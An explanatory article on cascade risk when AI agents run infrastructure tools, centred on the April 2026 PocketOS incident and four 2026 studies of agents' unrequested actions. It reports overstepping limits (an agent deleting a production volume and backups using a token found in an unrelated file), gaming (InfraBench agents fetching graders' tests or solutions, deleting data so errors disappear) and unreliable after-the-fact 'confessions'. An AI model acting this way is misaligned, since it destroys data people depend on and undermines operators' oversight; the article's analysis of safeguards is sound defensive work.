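# Cascade risk in AI agent tool chains: how one agent action can reach production data and its backups

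## Agents, infrastructure tools and the checks between them

Cascade risk in AI agent tool chains is the risk that one action by an AI agent spreads through connected systems and destroys data that people depend on, in the worst case along with its backups. An agent here means a language model run in a loop by software, which carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result to the model. Engineers increasingly connect agents to infrastructure tools, the programs and interfaces that create, change and delete servers, databases and storage. Even without an attacker, an agent doing ordinary work can delete the wrong thing, as one did at the software company PocketOS in April 2026.

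The damage from a wrong step depends largely on what lies between the model and the storage. Most of those parts are older than language models, as are the ideas for guarding them.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a surrounding program sends it a task and a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in those inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the output, such as a file's contents or an error message, to what the model receives next. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the same cycle as repeated model calls in which earlier outputs guide later actions. The planner is the part of the agent that picks the next action, and it is normally the model itself.

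Suppose somebody asks an agent why a test website is slow. The agent lists the running programs and finds nothing odd. It then checks the disk, finds it 97 per cent full, and proposes deleting some old files. Nobody asked for a deletion or planned these steps in advance. However, the model can inspect or change the system only through ordinary software, which can reject its requests.

One way to refuse calls is to fix the list of tools. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which designers declare every tool beforehand and the software around the agents rejects calls to any others. Its sample application is a trip planner whose tools look up timetables and fares. With tools this narrow, the list gives a fair picture of what the agents can do.

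An agent with a shell and a network connection can do more than its list of tools shows. A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and coding agents often have one because so much engineering work is done there. It can start any program on the machine, read any file open to the user account it runs under, and run scripts the agent has just written. With network access, it can also send requests to outside services, using any passwords or keys in those files. An agent given only two tools, "edit files" and "run commands", may therefore still be able to delete a company's database. A check that looks only at the tool's name would not prevent this, because it lets every shell command through.

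### Data, disks and tokens

A database is a program that keeps records on a disk and answers queries about them. One way an agent can destroy those records is by operating on the data directly, for example by sending a query that deletes every customer record. The database checks whether the agent's account has permission to delete, and it usually keeps a log of changes that may help an administrator undo the damage.

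An agent can also ask the cloud provider to delete the disk that holds the data. This request never reaches the database, so the database's permissions don't apply to it. If the log is on the same disk, the log is lost too. A read-only database account prevents destructive queries but doesn't stop the agent from deleting the disk.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a "protected subsystem" as a set of programs and data in which only those programs can reach the data directly and outsiders must use fixed entry points. A database looks like a protected subsystem from the website's side, but it isn't one if somebody can delete the disk it is stored on.

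A request to delete a disk normally goes through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. The request names an operation and a resource, such as "delete disk 42", and includes a token, a long string of characters that the service accepts as proof of authority. Tokens are one kind of credential; keys and logins are others. The service first checks that the token is valid, then that the request falls within the token's scope, meaning the operations, environments and resources it can be used for. If both checks pass, the service carries out the request. The checks are the same whether a person, a script or a language model sent the request, and regardless of what the sender was trying to achieve.

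Saltzer and Schroeder call such an object a "capability", an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of its holder's authority. Sotiropoulos notes that agents often reuse credentials that turn up in their context, their memory or a tool's output, even when nobody meant to pass those credentials on. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, and leaks it to a less privileged agent when handing over a task. The less privileged agent can then delete a private repository. An attacker exploits the leak in his example, but a mistake by that agent could do the same damage. The damage an agent can do therefore depends on every token it can reach, which may be more than anyone deliberately gave it.

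### The terms, at one small company

The examples below illustrate the remaining terms using one imaginary company. It has six people, runs a booking site for music teachers, and rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Live data | The records that the running service reads and changes | This week's lesson bookings |
| Production | The environment that real customers use | The public site and its database |
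| Staging | A rehearsal environment for trying out changes | A second site with invented teachers and pupils |
| Snapshot | A point-in-time copy of a disk or database, often managed by the same service as the original | The provider copies the database disk at 2 a.m. and keeps the copy in the same account |
| Backup | A copy for recovery after a loss; it is independent if no credential able to destroy the original can also destroy the copy | A nightly export to another provider, under a login that only the founder has |
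| Gate | A check outside the model that must pass before an action takes effect and that the agent cannot satisfy by itself | The provider deletes a production disk only after a second employee approves on her own phone |
| Ungated path | A chain of possible steps from the planner to a resource that passes through no gate | The agent opens a shell, finds a token in a settings file and sends a deletion request that takes effect at once |
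| Blast radius | Everything that one action or one credential can damage | That token covers both sites, their disks and the snapshots |

The separation between staging and production depends on correct configuration. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies*, an article that draws on work at Google, warns that a badly configured test server can leak fake data into production and that experiments can accidentally send requests to production servers. A token that is valid in both environments connects them in the same way, even if the dashboard labels them as separate.

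Snapshots need similar care. A snapshot taken at 2 a.m. protects against a botched software update at noon, but not against a token that can delete both the disk and its snapshots.

Some safeguards that people rely on are not gates under this definition. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never delete anything in production" is not a gate, because only the model applies it. Nor is a confirmation prompt if the agent can type "yes" for itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, takes the same view of instructions in its 2026 list for applications built on language models. It warns developers against using system prompts and other hidden instructions as the only control on what a model may do, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the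 project's leads: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They would rather have a system in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Much of the list concerns attackers, but the advice also applies to ordinary mistakes.

### Complete mediation, the older idea behind the gate

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information. One of them, complete mediation, reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They picture a wall around each object, with a door where a guard compares something he knows with something the visitor has.

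The principle that every access must be checked explicitly covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Backups belong to recovery and maintenance, which are easy to forget when a team thinks about who can read and write the main database. If the booking site guards its database closely but lets any valid token delete snapshots, it fails to check whether the token's holder is authorized to delete them.

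Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since authority can change in the meantime. The same problem arises with agents when an approval remains in effect after it has served its purpose. For example, an employee's approval at ten o'clock for the agent to clear out staging does not authorize it to do anything in production at eleven.

They also ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", which is close to the search for ungated paths. Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the rules on who has access, whether he can change who may change those rules, and so on. If O'Hara is replaced by an agent and the file by a production disk, the question soon becomes too complicated to answer from memory. This is the reason for drawing a dependency graph, a diagram of what can invoke, obtain or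 change what.

Complete mediation can't prevent every accidental deletion, because it checks only whether an agent is authorized to act. An agent with a valid but very broad token can pass every check and still delete data it shouldn't. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, observes that the most damaging cases often involve an agent doing something it was technically allowed to do. It offers no figures for this, but the logic is sound.

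A gate therefore draws on another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people or programs. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to do the harm, and accident is the case that matters here. Least privilege, the rule that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires, complements the gate by limiting the damage from whatever gets through. The glossary of the 1975 paper defines something like a gate, a "prescript", as a rule to follow before access that leaves room for human judgment.

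Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes, because such features won't stop a determined user. But mistakes are most of the problem when an agent is doing ordinary work. A waiting period before a deletion takes effect can save a company's data, even though Saltzer and Schroeder would have seen little security value in it.

The guard's location also matters. Augé and colleagues put theirs in the software that runs the agents, where it can check every tool call and block it before it runs. A guard at the storage service checks the deletion request itself, including one sent by a script from inside a shell. The principle of complete mediation is a reason to put the guard at the storage service, because all routes to the disk meet there.

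### Two meanings of "cascade"

For stored data, a cascade is one action whose effects spread through dependent resources, including the copies meant for recovery. Suppose the agent at the booking site sends a single request that deletes the database disk. The database stops because its files are gone, the website stops because it has no database, and the provider removes the snapshots because its system treats them as part of the disk.

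Some of this is an ordinary outage. *Tracking and Controlling Microservice Dependencies* explains that the failure of a critical dependency spreads to whatever depends on it, and that recovery starts with whatever failed first. The website will come back once the database is restored. Losing the snapshots is worse because they are the means of restoring the database.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in six incidents that predate AI agents. One is the Boeing 737 MAX, where a single sensor fed the flight-control software, MCAS. In each incident, a defect at one layer caused harm at another because the system acted without an independent check. The book proposes allowing no consequential action on a single unverified input. This is close to the argument for gates, but the book is concerned with bad information, and a deletion can go wrong even when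 all the information is correct.

OWASP uses the same word for a different problem, one that requires several agents. Its separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, was published in December 2025 and includes "Cascading Failures" as its eighth entry, ASI08 (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, who co-leads that work, showed a summary of the list in January 2026, in a graphic still labelled "Release Candidate". It describes the entry as a fault that "propagates across interlinked agents" and grows through their chained actions. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes false signals that cascade through automated pipelines. The slides give an example of a false belief spreading this way, in which a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, other defence agents treat the alert as correct, and together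 they shut down parts of a healthy network.

A deletion by a single agent can set off a long chain of failures through disks, databases and snapshots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that an error in a single-agent system stays isolated, while an error among several agents can start a chain. That distinction is reasonable for a wrong answer, which does little harm until somebody acts on it, but it doesn't hold for a deletion.

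In practice the categories overlap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, applies ASI08 when a fault spreads "across agents, sessions, workflows, or a fleet", which is broader than spread from one agent to another. In another article, SC Media paraphrases OWASP's entry more broadly still, as the growth of an initial defect into system-wide impact. Of the registry's 451 incidents within the list's scope, 350 carry more than one code. OWASP's launch post illustrates "Rogue Agents" (ASI10) with a case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database. Anyone who searches OWASP's material for deletions only under "Cascading Failures" will therefore miss some of the most relevant cases.

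The two problems also need different fixes. Sotiropoulos recommends signed messages between agents as a defense against spoofing, but these do not protect a company whose only agent holds a token that can delete the disk and all its snapshots. That company needs a token with fewer permissions, a check on commands before they reach the disk, and a copy of the data that the token cannot reach.

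## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026, step by step

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on the company's systems deleted its production database along with the recent backups. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider that calls its disks "volumes".

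Nearly everything known about the event comes from PocketOS and Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X the next day. Readwise, a service for saving articles, has a full copy of the post, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A matching copy on the text-sharing site Rentry, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, is time-stamped 26 April. After recovering the data, Railway replied with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, whom Crane identifies as Railway's head of solutions.

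| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to delete | The agent acted unasked, during a staging task | The same |
| Token | Made for managing web domains, but "every token is effectively root" | Account-wide; narrower types existed |
| Request | No confirmation and no delay | The same, though the dashboard had a 48-hour delay |
| Backups | In the same volume, and lost with it | The deletion made them look unavailable |
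| Recovery | From a copy three months old, as of his post | All the data; Railway keeps off-site disaster backups |

The accounts conflict over the token and the backups but agree on most other points. Railway could check its own records for the request and the token's scope, and it admitted both even though they reflect badly on its design. But it could not see the Cursor session, so its agreement about what happened there counts for little. When Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on a local machine while fixing something unrelated, he is presumably relying on Crane.

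No independent investigation of these details has appeared. Crane's post doesn't include the session log, and Abdelwahab's doesn't include Railway's server logs. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the event, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary with a warning not to treat it as an official view. Both it and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* report a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is the time that had passed since the deletion, and his customers were already working from the old backup by then.

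### A staging task and a stray token

Crane says the agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which normally means that one program rejected another's password or key. The agent then tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

Crane doesn't say what failed to match. A database packaged for the cloud often saves its password to disk the first time it starts, so erasing the disk and restarting the database clears a password error, but also deletes all the data. It is not known whether the agent was attempting this fix.

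If Cursor had held each command until a person approved it, the chain could have ended there. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands harmful to production, and he describes a Plan Mode that Cursor markets as limiting the agent to reading until somebody approves its plan. He doesn't say which of these features were on that Friday, so it is unclear whether one failed or PocketOS had never turned one on. The safeguards he does say were in place were written rules in Cursor's system prompt and the project's configuration, which only the model could apply.

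The agent needed a token to delete anything on Railway. By Crane's account, it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains for its services through Railway's command-line program. If the agent had run under a user account that couldn't open that file, it would not have had the token. According to Crane, PocketOS hadn't blocked the agent's access to the file because nobody there knew the token was dangerous, and the company would never have stored it if it had known.

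### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume's identifier, and had violated every principle it was given.

The agent's reply is poor evidence of why it acted. The model generated the reply afterwards from the session record and Crane's question. It had no stored account of its reasons beyond whatever it had written at the time. It would probably have produced a similar apology if a person had typed the command and the record had attributed it to the agent. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be cautious about the details, since some came from the chatbot itself. Several commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site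 for programmers, objected to the word "confession" for the same reason.

Crane says the rules quoted in the agent's reply are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, so the model had probably received them. However, the quoted rule about destructive actions concerns commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a cloud disk through an API is not a git command. Crane concludes that the agent explained "exactly which safety rules it ignored", but this rule as written didn't clearly cover the deletion.

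Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* uses "volume instance" to mean a volume in a specific environment, which suggests that several environments can share one volume identifier. The agent's request contained a volume identifier but no environment. The request may have been aimed at staging and reached production through the shared identifier, but neither company has confirmed this. Abdelwahab writes only that the request deleted a production volume.

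He also explains the agent's behaviour by saying that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift and that agents often misunderstand the difference between staging and production. That may be true of agents in general, but he cites nothing from this session to support it.

### Railway's four levels of authorization

Once the agent had the token, only the token's scope limited what it could do on Railway. Abdelwahab lists four levels of authorization, which Railway's *Public API* describes in more detail. A Railway workspace is a shared area that holds a team's projects, and each project can have several environments.

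| Level | What it reaches | Could it have deleted PocketOS's production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the account holder may do, in every workspace | Yes; Railway says this was the level of the token used |
| Workspace token | All resources in one workspace | Yes, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Not if issued for staging; probably, if issued for production |
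| OAuth, a standard way for a user to let an outside application act for them | Whatever the user approves | Depends on the permissions approved |

Crane's claim that every token is effectively root, meaning it has unrestricted access, is too strong. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described tokens limited to one team and told customers not to share account-wide tokens with anyone.

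Crane does have a point about operations, though. Railway describes no account, workspace or project token that can change domains but can't delete volumes. The narrowest token that suited PocketOS was a project token for the environment that used the domains. It would have limited the possible damage, but if that environment was production, as seems likely, the token could probably still have deleted the production volume and the database with it.

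The companies largely agree on how PocketOS got such a broad token. Crane says the token creation page gave no warning. Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Other customers were confused too. In jjao's *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer whose workspace token was failing learned that the job needed an account token, and admitted they hadn't known the two were different.

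### One deletion, two sets of rules

The agent sent a single volumeDelete request. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance for anyone to step in.

A person deleting the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have faced several checks. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, which Abdelwahab wrote before the incident, describes them. Railway first adds the deletion to a set of staged changes, which take effect only when the user deploys them. It then checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor. After that it emails the administrators and waits 48 hours, during which they can cancel the deletion.

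The API deleted the volume immediately. In the code that Abdelwahab published in the earlier post, Railway delays a deletion only if the calling program asks for a delay and supplies both the user and the set of staged changes. A bare API request has no staged changes, which may be why the deletion wasn't delayed, although Abdelwahab says only that the agent used a "legacy endpoint". He describes how the API had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". A mutation is a request that changes something. Automated deployment scripts relied on this behaviour, and Railway handled the agent's request the same way it handled theirs.

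Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, at least one Railway employee had told a customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a PostgreSQL database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them with volumeDelete, but picked the one with the production data. The customer then asked whether Railway had any copy, even a low-level snapshot from its own infrastructure. The thread doesn't show that the data was recovered.

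That post doesn't mention an agent. A person apparently mixed up two volumes and lost production data through the same request that the PocketOS agent later sent, so the hazard didn't depend on a language model.

Crane writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion. Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals test how a model or agent behaves. They can show how often an agent requests a deletion, but they don't change how the API handles the request, and the API had worked as Railway documented.

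On 10 April, another Railway customer had already blamed an agent for a deletion. In *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*, thwu1 (2026) wrote that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had removed an entire project and its databases. A helper expected Railway to have emailed a link for restoring the volumes, but the customer never found one. The thread doesn't show how the agent deleted the project, and it ends without a recovery.

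Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first suggestion is typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that. One commenter on Hacker News argued that the agent would have made two API calls as readily as one, so the real problem was its privileges. Another had built APIs in which a first request lists what would be deleted and returns a one-time code that a second request must include. That helps a person who reads the list, but an agent could submit the code itself. Crane also suggests approval by text message or email, which would prevent the agent from confirming its own request as long as it couldn't read the phone or the inbox.

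### The backups and the recovery

PocketOS had been relying on Railway's scheduled volume backups. Railway warns in a list of caveats in *Backups* that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups," but Crane complains that this fact was buried. After the deletion, the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, but the staff had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing from the restored database, though Stripe, the payment company, continued to bill them. An independent backup from the previous night would have reduced the loss to about a day's records.

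When Crane published his post, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, which Computing reports took two days. Tom's Hardware reproduces a message dated 27 April in which Crane says Cooper has told him of the recovery. The site describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. In his message, Crane confirms the recovery but doesn't say it was complete.

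Abdelwahab describes two kinds of backup. The ones a customer schedules looked unavailable in the dashboard because the API request triggered a cascading delete. He seems to mean that the deletion removed Railway's records of these backups, while the stored data may have survived. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case of events such as hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The post implies that PocketOS's data came from the disaster backups, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

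Crane couldn't restore the scheduled backups that weekend, whether they had been destroyed or merely hidden. Railway's guide to backing up PostgreSQL also supports his view of the backups' limits, stating that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data, "not against deleting the volume itself."

The disaster backups are harder to assess. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April asked for such a backup, and the employee offered none. Crane waited more than 30 hours without a definite answer. If Railway had these backups all along, restoring one customer's volume from them doesn't seem to have been routine.

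Many readers blamed Crane. Computing reports that users on X pointed to user error, and commenters on Hacker News criticised him for giving an agent access to such a token and for accepting no responsibility. The criticism is fair about the backups, because PocketOS could have kept a nightly copy elsewhere without Cursor or Railway changing anything. It is less fair about the token, because Railway admits that the token's scope was easy to misunderstand. One commenter sympathised with Crane for believing Cursor's advertised guarantees.

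### What Railway repaired

Within days, Railway changed volumeDelete, the API request PocketOS's agent had used. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard, and Railway delays deleting the backups too. A reply to the customer in sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* says dashboard deletions had a grace period for some time before Railway added one to the API request.

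Customers later ran into the new delay. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) reported in August that a volume seemed to survive every attempt to remove it. Railway replied automatically that the deletion was already scheduled and that nobody could shorten the wait. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer kept retrying because the API reported success while the volume stayed on the list. The customer suggested that the message say the volume was queued for deletion. An agent could misread the same response and try more drastic methods, much as alfer-svg did by attaching the volume to a new service and then deleting the service.

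After the two-day delay, the deletion goes ahead without anyone's approval unless somebody cancels it. The delay gives people time to notice, provided that someone reads the email. meirelon points out that if a volume has no service attached, the dashboard shows neither the volume nor the pending deletion.

Railway has done less about tokens. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose between them, but Railway's documentation still doesn't describe any account, workspace or project token limited to particular operations. He also recommends using Railway's newer tools for agents instead of the raw API.

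The repair doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's data. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a PostgreSQL volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour window applied if the customer had deleted the original volume, but not if they had wiped it. In September, pernorrgren's *Volume data loss* requested any copy Railway might hold of tables that had turned up empty. The volume was intact but had no backups configured, and Railway replied that it couldn't recover data lost in place.

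## How often agents take destructive steps nobody asked for

The PocketOS agent deleted a production disk during a task that didn't call for it, but one incident can't show how often agents do such things. Four studies from 2026 measure something related, though none measures that frequency directly. One measures how often agents change the wrong thing when given vague instructions. Another searches real coding sessions for complaints, a third searches the logs of a repair benchmark for dangerous commands, and the last compares infrastructure changes proposed by agents and by people. The results range from well under 1 per cent to more than half, largely because the studies count different events.

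### Vague instructions

An agent given a vague instruction can ask what it means or guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents guess with their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, which contains 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They modelled each one on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour, including GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

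For each task, they wrote a complete instruction by hand and produced 31 variants by substituting phrases. Three things vary:

- Intent (four levels): the instruction may state the action fully, or it may leave out the context and hint that the agent is working in production.
- Target (four levels): the instruction may give an object's full, unique name, or use a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
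- Blast radius (two levels): the instruction places the work either on a contained resource or on a shared or production one, where a mistake affects others and can't be undone.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts altogether. The files, tools and correct action are the same in all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour should come from the wording.

The agents worked in isolated containers, with real programs such as git where possible and imitations of heavier services. They could run any command without approval. After each run, a script compared the environment with its original state. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had changed an object other than the intended one, and excess scope if the agent had done more than the task required, for example by using a broader or more destructive command. Ji and colleagues count either error as an overstep.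 A run is a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended without overstepping.

They tested three models in three coding agents, OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex:

| Agent and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs in which it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
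| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs in the paper. The abstract gives the range as 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, but that covers only the runs in which the agent acted. The figures for uncompleted runs are also a problem, because by the paper's definitions safe successes, oversteps and uncompleted runs should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to between 115 and 121. The overstep rates look sound, since adding them to the safe-success rates gives the separately reported rates of action.

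DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most oversteps, because it nearly always went ahead. Haiku often asked questions in both Codex and OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model a tool for asking the user. Explicit refusals were rare everywhere, at 2.5 per cent of runs or less.

The type of missing detail made a large difference. These rates cover only the runs in which an agent acted:

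| Detail | Level | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Clearest | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target | Vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent | Clearest | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent | Vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Blast radius | Contained | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Blast radius | Shared or production | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Agents did poorly on the vaguest targets partly because of how the test was designed. If several objects fit the description, an agent that picks one will often be wrong, however capable it is. It is more telling that agents acted in 59.5 per cent of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9 per cent when the instruction named the target in full. Even when the target was fully named, agents exceeded the scope in almost a third of the runs in which they acted.

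Agents acted on shared or production resources almost as often (64.0 per cent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 per cent). Ji and colleagues conclude that agents react to missing information but hardly at all to how much damage a command could do. However, the two conditions differed only in the instruction's wording. An agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same files in both, which may have weakened the warning.

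An overstep isn't necessarily destructive. Some tasks involve adding a label to an issue or a comment to an investigation, where a mistake costs little. Still, excess scope was most common in tasks on running systems. It occurred in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic, and in 77.2 per cent of those on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In the other seven areas, it ranged from 14.4 to 37.6 per cent. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to shared controls such as routing rules, where a change meant for one service affects others. They treat the 77.2 per cent as a trend rather than a precise estimate because that area has few tasks. (Their catalogue lists seven and their discussion of limitations says three.)

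These rates don't predict how often agents will overstep in real use. Three-quarters of the prompts don't fully specify the target, and real instructions may be clearer or vaguer. During the tests, nobody could answer an agent's questions or stop its commands. Each task also has only one approved outcome, so the script may have marked down reasonable alternatives.

Two of the three models are their makers' small versions, and stronger ones might do better. But the newest models still have trouble staying within scope. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a September 2026 Reuters story published by CNA, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

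### Complaints in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Most of the sessions came from chat histories that developers published on GitHub between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from developers who agreed to share logs of agents they ran from the command line.

The study looks for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent genuine.

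The most common problem was the agent breaking an explicit constraint, which happened in 38.33 per cent of episodes, or about 6,200. This is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and most of these violations have little to do with destruction. They include writing more code than the developer wanted, marking a task as done without approval, and asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to, although asking is often the right response in UnderSpecBench.

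In 10.2 per cent of episodes, a separate category, agents went beyond the request. In one session, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the presentation's format, but the developer had wanted landscape.

Tang and colleagues also graded the damage. In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.44 per cent, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes (0.07 per cent), or about one session in 1,900 if each came from a different session. For example, one agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Five of the 11 episodes affected something outside the project, such as a cloud service.

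One of the 11 involved Terraform, a program that creates and changes cloud resources to match a set of text files. A developer wanted to let users log in to a website without a password. The website kept its accounts in a user pool, a user directory in Amazon's Cognito service. The agent edited the Terraform files in a way that replaced the pool, and the developer reported that this had destroyed existing user data. The agent then changed the pool's configuration again, and the developer learned from an error message that this change would have deleted the pool again. The developer undid the code changes, had to recover the pool's state by hand, and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

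Tang and colleagues classify this as a broken constraint, but they write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. In the quoted messages, the developer objects only after the first loss. The agent seems to have treated the change as an ordinary edit to a login setting, as a careless engineer might.

The count of 11 is uncertain. Experts who checked a sample of the damage grades agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 64 per cent of them, although the two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 71 per cent. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions and report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2 per cent of episodes. This is a weak check on the 0.07 per cent figure, because a rate more than twenty times as high would still be below 2 per cent.

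The count leaves out private company projects, where agents may have access to more valuable data, and any damage that nobody mentioned in the chat. Developers may also have kept the number down by watching their agents. Of the problems with a resolution visible in the log, 91.49 per cent took an explicit correction from the developer. Tang and colleagues warn that this supervision will be harder to keep up as developers delegate longer tasks.

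Agents run from the command line cause a different mix of problems than agents in code editors. Broken constraints make up 49.49 per cent of command-line episodes, compared with 32.26 per cent in editors. Damage done by command-line agents was also more often to something outside the project (7.82 per cent, compared with 1.60 per cent in editors). The two groups used different agents for different work, so the command line may not be the cause. Over time, developers made fewer complaints per message, but a growing share of those complaints were about broken constraints.

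### Commands in a repair benchmark

Developers can complain only about what they notice, but *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the commands agents ran. It gave agents 12 repair and setup jobs, such as restoring power to a server or recovering a damaged database, with full administrator rights on the machines. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model, with three attempts at each job, for a total of 648 attempts.

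Logs are available for 515 of the attempts and contain 16,511 commands. A language model reviewed the commands for seven kinds of dangerous action, and the study reports 27 flagged commands from 16 attempts. With 22 of these commands, the agent looked for the tests that would grade it, ran them or fetched the published solution. With two, it switched off a security protection far more widely than the job required.

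The remaining three were destructive actions on files. They include cases from jobs involving Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Agents asked to reconcile the data or fix a network fault deleted live copies, or wiped a machine to force it to rejoin the others. Deleting data that an agent was asked to repair can make the error go away, and a quick check would then show a healthy system.

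Three in 16,511 commands is about one in 5,500, and three in 515 attempts is at most 0.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues caution against reading the counts as a measured risk and say that the absence of a flag doesn't show that an agent was safe. They kept the flagged commands but no complete record of which others the reviewing model examined and cleared. The model may also have missed dangerous commands or misjudged them. Some combinations have hardly any logs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, has no flags, but only one of its 36 attempts has a log.

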